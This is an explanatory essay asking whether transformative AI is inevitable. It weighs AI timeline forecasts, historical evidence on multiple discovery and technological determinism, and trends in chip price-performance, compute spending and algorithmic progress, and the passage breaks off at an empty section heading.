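# Is the arrival of transformative AI inevitable?

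## What does it mean to call advanced AI inevitable?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI had not done so by December 2026, but several large companies were working toward it, and some people in and around the field consider its arrival inevitable. They usually argue that computing keeps getting cheaper, that researchers keep finding better methods, and that the potential profit is so large that someone will build transformative AI whatever any one government, company or scientist decides.

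The comparison with the industrial revolution rests on an argument about labor. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an older article from the research group Epoch AI, lays it out. If AI can do most of the important tasks in the economy, the growth of the workforce is no longer limited by how fast people raise children, because companies can copy software cheaply and build more chips to run it on. The AI workers also invent things, which makes later AI workers better. In simple models of economic growth, the economy then grows at least ten times faster than it does today.

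Most accounts of AI progress start from compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. The other main input is algorithmic progress, which means improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved about every nine months. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. For example, a developer with four times the compute and methods that need half as much for the same result has eight times the effective compute.

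An outcome is overdetermined when it has several sufficient causes, so that removing any one of them would not prevent it. A barn that catches fire from both a lightning strike and a dropped lantern would have burned down even if nobody had dropped the lantern. People who call AI inevitable often mean something similar, that if one company were removed, another would build the same thing. But an overdetermined outcome can still depend on a condition that all of its causes require. The barn burned only because it was made of wood, and rival AI developers may likewise depend on something they all share.

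### Four claims under one word

"Inevitable" covers at least four claims, and people often slide from one to another:

1. Transformative AI will arrive eventually.
2. It will arrive on roughly the present schedule.
3. No single actor can change the date.
4. All actors together cannot change the date.

The claim that transformative AI will arrive eventually is weak, because even someone who expects it in 2150, after a century of prohibition, accepts it. The claim that it will arrive on a particular schedule is partly a prediction about what people will choose, and it could come true simply because nobody tries to slow down. Epoch AI's article predicts faster growth "unless we coordinate to deliberately slow AI-driven growth".

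The remaining two claims concern what people can do. If all actors together cannot change the date, then no single actor can, because one actor holding back while the rest carry on is among the things the whole group could do. The reverse does not follow. Suppose three companies would reach the same milestone in January, April and July 2030. The arrival date is when the first company reaches it, which is January. If the leader gives up, arrival moves to April, and if either of the others gives up, it does not move. So no company acting alone can shift the date by more than three months, but if all three wait two years, arrival moves to January 2032.

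If company *i* would reach the milestone at time *tᵢ*, the arrival date is min(*t₁*, *t₂*, …, *tₙ*). One company's withdrawal can postpone that date at most until the next company would reach the milestone, while a delay of length *d* observed by every company postpones it by *d*.

The example suggests that the claim about single actors is slightly overstated, since a leader can move the date by the length of its lead. The example also treats the companies as independent, but the leader's withdrawal would affect its rivals. They might slow down because they could no longer learn from it, or speed up because they gained its engineers, chips and customers.

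"Cannot" is also ambiguous. It could mean that slowing down would not change when transformative AI arrives, or that competition prevents a company from slowing down at all. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI without ending it. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and the chief executive of Anthropic. They would have had no reason to ask for this if they thought all actors together were powerless. But they also conceded that the tools did not yet exist, so their signatures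 are evidence that insiders believed pacing was possible, but do not prove that it would work.

### What would count as arrival

Testing these claims requires a definition of what is supposed to arrive. The popular term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is not much help. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, complain that it has no precise meaning. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no one-sentence definition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related point about the word "timelines" in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishing the time until a system has a particular capability, the time until AI has some effect in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

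Transformative AI is itself a definition by effects, and effects can lag well behind the system that causes them. A date is easier to fix for a capability. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, use two such milestones:

- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, offer a practical test: a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
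- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI that can do nearly all white-collar work at the level of top experts.

The researcher milestone affects when everything after it arrives, because AI that does AI research helps build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Top-expert-dominating AI is closer to transformative AI, but a company could have it for months before it had much effect on the wider economy, and physical work would still be left to automate.

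No AI had reached either milestone by December 2026, though AI systems could already do a great deal, especially where a computer can check the answer. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, commenting on the July statement, cited superhuman feats of software engineering and breakthroughs at the frontier of mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were becoming harder to measure. AI systems were weaker at tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found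 none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on ordinary paid work varied with the test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models their own organization's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best models scored 65% on average. The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is stricter because human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the finished work. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the best model passed on 16.1% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% for the best model in October 2025.

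### An early forecast and a late one

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

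This was a sharp revision. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November, and its most bullish member had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The new estimates also depend on the method. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that fit METR's figure, the median date was February 2027. Extrapolating from AI company staff's self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028.

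A forecast that changes this much after one report could change back after the next. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Others drew similar conclusions from the report, with different levels of confidence. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz agreed that shorter timelines were right but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

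*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

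The word "assuming" makes this forecast conditional. Multiplying the 25% by the 80% gives about a 20% chance that this AGI arrives by 2039. By the same rough arithmetic, arrival becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline year.

The two forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher masters one occupation, possibly in secret and at great expense, whereas the institute's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and good at every desk job. Top-expert-dominating AI is a fairer comparison. It could arrive earlier than the institute's AGI because it need not be on sale or cheap, but it has to match top experts, while the institute's AGI only has to reach the 90th percentile. The two milestones are so similar that a 35–65% chance of the first before 2028 is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of the second by 2039,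 so the forecasters disagree about timing as well as definitions.

Timing may explain some of it, since the survey closed almost six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on May 8, while the survey was still open.

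Forecasts also depend heavily on whether skill at checkable work carries over to the rest of research. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America noted. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to observe, as in choosing a new research direction. Someone who expects researchers to overcome this obstacle soon will find 2027 reasonable, while someone who expects it to persist will predict a later date.

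The survey also suggests that some experts expect enormous change without AGI as the institute defined it. Experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture or greater. The figure for AGI by about the same date was roughly 20%. The comparison is inexact because it mixes averages with medians.

Even the early forecast does not support the claim that people cannot change the date. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project explained that its forecasts are "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". It deliberately left out any decision to slow down.

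### Who holds what

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs entirely, argues that technologies emerge soon after they become possible and that attempts to block them "will only delay the inevitable". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but still wants to go slowly enough to steer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the US lead over China is far too short to allow a delay of many years, which is why the AI Futures Project wants one by international agreement. Critics including Hanna and Bender, Westervelt (2026), in *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, and O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics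 Of Superintelligence*, treat inevitability as a story told by people who would benefit if it came true.

None of these writers quite claims that all actors together could not change when advanced AI arrives. Barnett and colleagues come closest, but even they allow for delay. They think it is impossible to give up permanently a technology with such large advantages. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about how long a delay could last and whether anyone should want one.

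## Why think that inventions arrive once their preconditions exist?

The case for inevitable AI usually rests on the general claim that once the things an invention depends on exist, someone will make it fairly soon. Technological determinism is the broader view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. Barnett and colleagues defend a strong version. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which can be dammed for a while but will still reach the valley floor. They argue that whatever people choose now, they will end up with much the same inventions in much the same order.

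Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before someone could generate it. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the tech tree, and they hold that people discover it rather than design it. Dependence alone only shows that an invention can't arrive before its preconditions. The telescope could have come a decade or a millennium after lens grinding. To argue that inventions don't come late either, Barnett and colleagues point to inventors who reached the same result independently, and to societies that developed the same technologies without contact with each other.

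In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that smelters still use to make aluminum. They dissolved aluminum oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passed an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the US patent office with nearly the same design for a telephone. The office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's notice as the thirty-ninth. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), adds that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880.

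The sociologist Robert K. Merton called multiple discovery, in which different people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, "in principle the dominant pattern" in science. In the passage, which Barnett and colleagues quote, he treats discoveries made only once as exceptions that need a special explanation. A discovery credited to one person may still fit the pattern in principle, because several others may have been close behind and dropped the problem when they read that someone had solved it.

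The main evidence from separated societies is the similarity between the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had been developing apart for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519. Both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out streets in grids around a plaza, used currency and the number zero, and kept standing armies and tax officials under a monarch. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but have much the same parts. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies facing the same problem tend to develop the same technology.

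### How often people make the same discovery

In 1922, Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 cases of multiple discovery, in which more than one team independently made the same discovery. But the list doesn't show how common multiple discovery is, because that also requires counting the discoveries that only one team made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together several attempts to do so.

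In 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Although 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at some point in their careers, only 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein got a similar figure from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and usually deposit each result in a shared database before publishing it. They used the database to check almost the whole field for teams unknowingly working on the same protein, and found that this happened for 2.9% of proteins. Painter and colleagues looked at new technical terms in evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6% of the lasting ones first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the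 rate of simultaneous discovery, because one author might have written both papers.

The figure is far lower for patents. Until 2013, when two applicants claimed the same invention, the US patent office ran a formal proceeding to decide who had it first. It issued 1,329 of these decisions between 1998 and 2014. Even if every one involved a real coincidence, that is about 0.02% of the successful applications from the period. The true rate of double invention is probably higher, since an inventor who learns that someone else has filed has little reason to file too. Scientists in the same position can still publish. According to INSEAD Knowledge, journals sometimes print very similar papers next to each other so that both teams share the credit, but this doesn't happen with technological inventions. Some of these "twin" papers are more alike than others, so any count depends on how similar two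 results must be to qualify as the same discovery.

An arrival date depends on the gap between the first discovery and the one that would have replaced it. Researchers can rarely observe that gap, because the people who might have made the second discovery hear about the first and move on to something else. Clancy estimates it indirectly. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea in any given year is *p*, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2–3%, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have published an idea 20 years after one researcher drops it. By the same formula, the median wait for a replacement is between about 23 and 34 years.

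That is a long way from the few hours between Bell and Gray or the month between von Ohain and Whittle. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, but Clancy points out that it might rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around a gap. The formula also treats a minor protein and the telephone alike. Overall, Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much less common for other ideas.

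This helps the determinist a good deal. Few technologies have had as many people convinced of their importance in advance as advanced AI. If the yearly chance of a replacement is 50% instead of 3%, the chance of still having none after 20 years is about one in a million. But the yearly chance is high for big ideas because many people work on them, and they do so because someone pays them to and nobody stops them.

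Evidence from periods when scientists could not talk to each other also counts against a fixed path. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. Mathematics also split during the Cold War. Borjas and Doran describe whole subfields that Soviet mathematicians developed and Americans hardly worked on. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

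Both groups started from much the same knowledge and had plenty of talent, yet they went in different directions. The determinist can reply that neither group missed anything with an obvious and immediate payoff. Clancy adds that it is far from clear that reuniting the two communities made a great difference to the quality of mathematics.

### Replacing one inventor and stopping all of them

If Bell had never filed his patent application, the world would have had Gray's telephone at about the same time. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that no single actor can do much to change when a widely sought invention arrives. Barnett and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that people in general have little control over which technologies appear, but multiple discovery is much weaker evidence for that.

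When two people invent the same thing at about the same time, it is usually because they worked under similar conditions. Hall and Héroult both had access to electric current and could expect to sell cheap aluminum. Bell and Gray both lived in a country with a telegraph industry and a patent system that rewarded whoever came first. Without one of the inventors, those conditions remain and someone else makes the invention, but losing the conditions affects every inventor who relied on them.

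Suppose ten teams each have a 20% chance of making an invention in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If one team gives up, that falls only to 87%. But if a loss of funding everywhere, or a ban that all ten teams obey, cuts each team's chance to 2%, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 18%. The historical coincidences resemble the case where one team gives up. They don't show what a shared ban would do, because nobody was trying to stop the world's inventors from making aluminum, telephones or jet engines.

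Another bias is that the record contains only inventions that somebody made. An idea that was feasible for 300 years but that nobody ever had leaves no patent and no rival claimants. Even a very late invention looks normal unless someone asks when it first became possible. Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the example of the seat belt on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. A seat belt does not require a combustion engine, so people could have had it ready before the first car, yet drivers waited decades for it. Such examples count against the claim that inventions follow quickly once their preconditions exist. It is hard to say how many there are, because nobody can list everything that people could have invented but did not.

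A determinist could fairly answer that the seat belt is a poor comparison for AI, because carmakers did not expect a fortune from seat belts or fear ruin if a rival built them first. But a determinist who gives this answer concedes that timing depends on what people want and fear as well as on what the technology requires.

### Societies that took other paths

Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies to Barnett and colleagues section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He returns to their own example and points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago is not convinced, because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs instead of hitching the llamas to carts. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer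 for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. In large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, people never invented the state and solved coordination problems in other ways.

A determinist can count Roman concrete as a delay, because people forgot how to make it but eventually worked it out again. The wheel is a stronger counterexample. People in the region had the idea, and the Maya had built long raised roads, often ten to twelve feet wide, yet nobody there used a cart.

 

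Another possible answer is that premodern societies were too small, poor or isolated to be good evidence about modern technology. Maas accepts in *No True Scotland* that recent history is the better guide, but sees no principled way to exclude the rest. If we define a "real" civilization as one with monuments and a standing army, it is circular to conclude that all civilizations converged on them. Barnett and colleagues list both among the things the Aztecs and the Spanish shared. Cahokia, in North America, was a powerful, hierarchical society without writing. Counting only the societies that led toward the industrial revolution does not help much either, because historians disagree about whether coal, dense populations, printing or a culture of improvement made the difference.

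Maas also warns that much of the evidence has vanished. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down. Stone and writing survive better than wood and speech, so the surviving record makes past societies look more alike than they were. Still, Maas wants to count convergent cases as well as divergent ones. A list of exceptions, like a list of coincidences, doesn't show how common such cases are unless we also know the total number of cases.

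### Competition between societies

Dafoe argues that societies might converge, even though people make real choices, because technology "merely opens the door" and military and economic competition pushes people through. Any way of living needs resources to last and spread, so it has to survive economic competition and, for most of history, war. Once one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

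Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Japan kept largely to itself for more than 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, showed what their cannons could do and promised to return with more. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry, and within several decades it was a great power. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the steppes of Asia would have had far less freedom to fall behind.

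Dafoe thinks this mechanism shows up over large regions and long periods. Historians who study a single invention closely see people with ideas and interests making decisions, and tend to reject determinism, while those who study centuries see steady trends and tend to accept it. He compares them to people studying water, who would correctly explain ripples by the wind and tides by the moon. A pattern that holds over centuries is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular technology will arrive in one decade or the next.

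The mechanism also explains the spread of technology better than its invention. Perry could threaten Japan with steamships because others had already invented them. Until some society has a technology, no society can be losing to a rival that uses it.

The determinist's best answer is that people can anticipate failure and act before it happens. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash, and a government can imagine losing to a rival with better AI and start building its own. But then the pressure comes from beliefs about what rivals will do, and an agreement that each side could verify might change those beliefs. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although fear of falling behind still motivates governments.

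### Eventually, but when?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more cautious claim, the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The reasoning is that neglected capabilities get easier to reach as science as a whole advances. Better instruments and deeper understanding may open an indirect route, or make the direct one so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom says the conjecture could fail in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or people might be able to develop the necessary technology but never do so, even while other research continues. A permanent and successful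 ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second.

The conjecture implies that people will obtain each capability eventually, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. It is consistent with AI arriving in 2030 or in 2530. Bostrom allows that funding one line of research over another can make some capabilities arrive sooner, and that if history were rerun, the industrial revolution might happen at a very different time or not at all. He also notes that having a capability does not mean using it. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the economy and society, so the conjecture would not guarantee it even if true.

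A claim with no deadline is also hard to refute. Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues can answer any example of a technology that a society never developed by saying that it needed more time. He also accuses them of changing their claim partway through. They begin by claiming that technologies in general emerge soon after they become possible, but end with a claim about technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages, which lets them set aside nuclear power and human cloning. The argument is circular if the only sign of an overwhelming advantage is that people built the technology.

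Judging the advantage before looking at the outcome avoids the circularity. Expected profits and military value can both be estimated in advance, and advanced AI would rank very high on either measure. The narrower claim is then a real prediction, but it rests on fewer past cases and still allows for delay.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that this kind of evidence can settle the matter. They study a neighboring dispute, over whether AGI will transform society at all, and argue that it depends on philosophies of history more than on technical facts. People disagree about how far back to look for trends and about whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it, keep up with them or fall behind. Confident extrapolations have predicted both too much growth and too little. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity"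 by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Theodore Modis, who believes that growth always levels off, fitted a curve in which internet use settled at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini are right that no measurement of today's AI can establish a law of technological history. But measurements do change what people expect in the near term. For example, the AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their forecast dates after METR's report on Anthropic.

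They also argue that if companies and governments are convinced AGI is coming, each will want to build it first, and their race will bring it closer. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. A determinist can accept this, since a self-fulfilling prophecy still comes true and one company that stops believing will not stop the others. But it means the outcome depends on beliefs that many people could revise together.

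Drago thinks AI's own history shows how much choices matter. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. He thinks decisions like these brought general AI decades closer.

Dafoe's account of the same history leaves much less room for choice. The basic ideas for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, someone was likely to find out what worked. On this view, a breakthrough can't come much before its preconditions exist, or long after. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about GPT-4. Dafoe also suspects that people exaggerate how far early choices lock in a technology. Wiblin suggested a middle position on electric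 cars, in which early investment could not have made them practical in the 1920s but might have brought them forward by five or ten years.

Neither Drago's estimate of decades nor Dafoe's window was measured, since nobody can rerun the history of AI without OpenAI or the transformer paper. Dafoe does at least identify the price of computing as what sets the date. That supports a fixed arrival date only if the price would keep falling whatever governments and AI developers decided.

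## Would chips and algorithms keep improving whatever anyone decided?

Each year, effective compute grows as developers spend more, algorithms improve, and a dollar of hardware buys more computation (growth in price-performance). Multiplying the three yearly growth factors gives the growth in effective compute.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The cost of training frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth and cheaper computation for the rest.

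Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts it at a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, but with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

### What makes chips cheaper

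Price-performance has risen unevenly, though it looks like the most automatic of the three. Epoch AI found that it grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average growth of 49% a year has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If Nvidia had released Blackwell a year later, the slow growth would probably have lasted longer.

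Each generation also takes more work than the one before. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The trend therefore depends on chipmakers deciding to keep raising their research budgets. Those decisions take years to affect products. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, by autumn 2026, so a chipmaker that cut research today would still have better chips to sell for a while.

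Part of the trend comes from pricing rather than technology. Google's TPU v6e chip gives about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. One reason is that Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while for Nvidia's chips it counts the sale price, which includes a large profit margin. If Nvidia accepted a smaller margin, price-performance would jump even if the chips stayed the same.

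The supply chain also runs through very few companies. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to Google and Amazon. All three design their chips but mostly pay the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and by late 2026 AI demand had made memory scarce. Replacing such suppliers is slow. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

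An interruption at TSMC or ASML would slow every AI developer at once, while the loss of one developer would leave the chip supply intact.

### Who pays for more of them

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 29, 2026. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips began.

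Raw computing power understates what newer chips can do. AI agents that work through long tasks need a lot of inference, which means running a trained model. Epoch AI estimated in November that capacity for this kind of work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute had grown 2.6 times. The estimate uses an index that considers memory and communication between chips as well as computing power. This growth matters for automated research because AI systems that do research rely on inference.

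The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the chip supply. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A developer can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips, which it can't do indefinitely. ClawdBytes (2026), summarizing the same article, reports that the largest cloud companies were raising capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with the 49% growth in price-performance, that would multiply new compute by 2.5 a year, which matches its growth. To keep compute growing fourfold, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from $1 trillion in 2027.

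Those budgets were already straining the companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and reported that this was still not enough to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Past that point, a company has to draw on savings or raise money from outside, so further growth in spending depends on investors still believing it will pay off.

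Electricity is another constraint. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the demand of New York state, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that shortages of energy or data will slow AI progress before 2030. But because data centers take so long to build, decisions already made will keep adding compute for a while. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest by January 2028.

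Once a company has built compute, other developers can easily buy or rent it. Elon Musk's xAI built the Colossus 1 data center to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, then agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If a developer leaves the race, others can still use its chips unless it refuses to sell or rent them.

### Did GPT-4 come as soon as it could?

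Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems arrive soon after their preconditions are met, and they cite GPT-4 as an example. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model at GPT-4's level first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so a gap of two years corresponds to a 25-fold increase. A company that wanted to train such a model in 2020 would have had to spend about 25 times as much as its leading rivals. OpenAI reached that scale in 2022 mainly because developers kept raising their budgets. If spending had stayed at its 2020 level and chips had improved by 49% a year, the 25-fold increase would have taken about eight years, until 2028, leaving aside better algorithms.

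Nvidia's revenue is also an odd way to date when compute "became available" if the question is whether the technology would arrive regardless of what people choose. Revenue rises when customers decide to buy more chips, so the date already reflects decisions to invest. And because frontier developers usually train the largest model they can afford, nearly any frontier model will use an amount of compute that was out of reach a few years earlier. The short gap between compute becoming available and being used is good evidence that someone was spending as fast as possible, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had.

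### Where better algorithms come from

Epoch AI's older article on compute lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insights that work on any hardware, methods that pay off only once there is enough compute to run them at scale, and trying many ideas, which takes compute for experiments. Only the first is independent of hardware. Algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in chess engines and in programs that solve logic puzzles, which would be a strange coincidence unless better hardware also led to better algorithms.

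Language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that depend on scale. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made less than a tenfold difference in efficiency.

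Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, and would reach 352 times at 2023 compute budgets if the trend continued. Another 3.7-fold gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains they could account for.

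If this is right, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from running a few good ideas on more and more chips. A researcher who invented the transformer but could run it only on small machines would have seen little of its benefit and might have dismissed it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that developers with the most compute gain the most from new methods.

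But the result relies on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and frontier models have many thousands of times more. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models behind recent gains in mathematics and coding. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the switch to reasoning models alone was equivalent to using ten times more training compute.

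### A model in which everything follows compute

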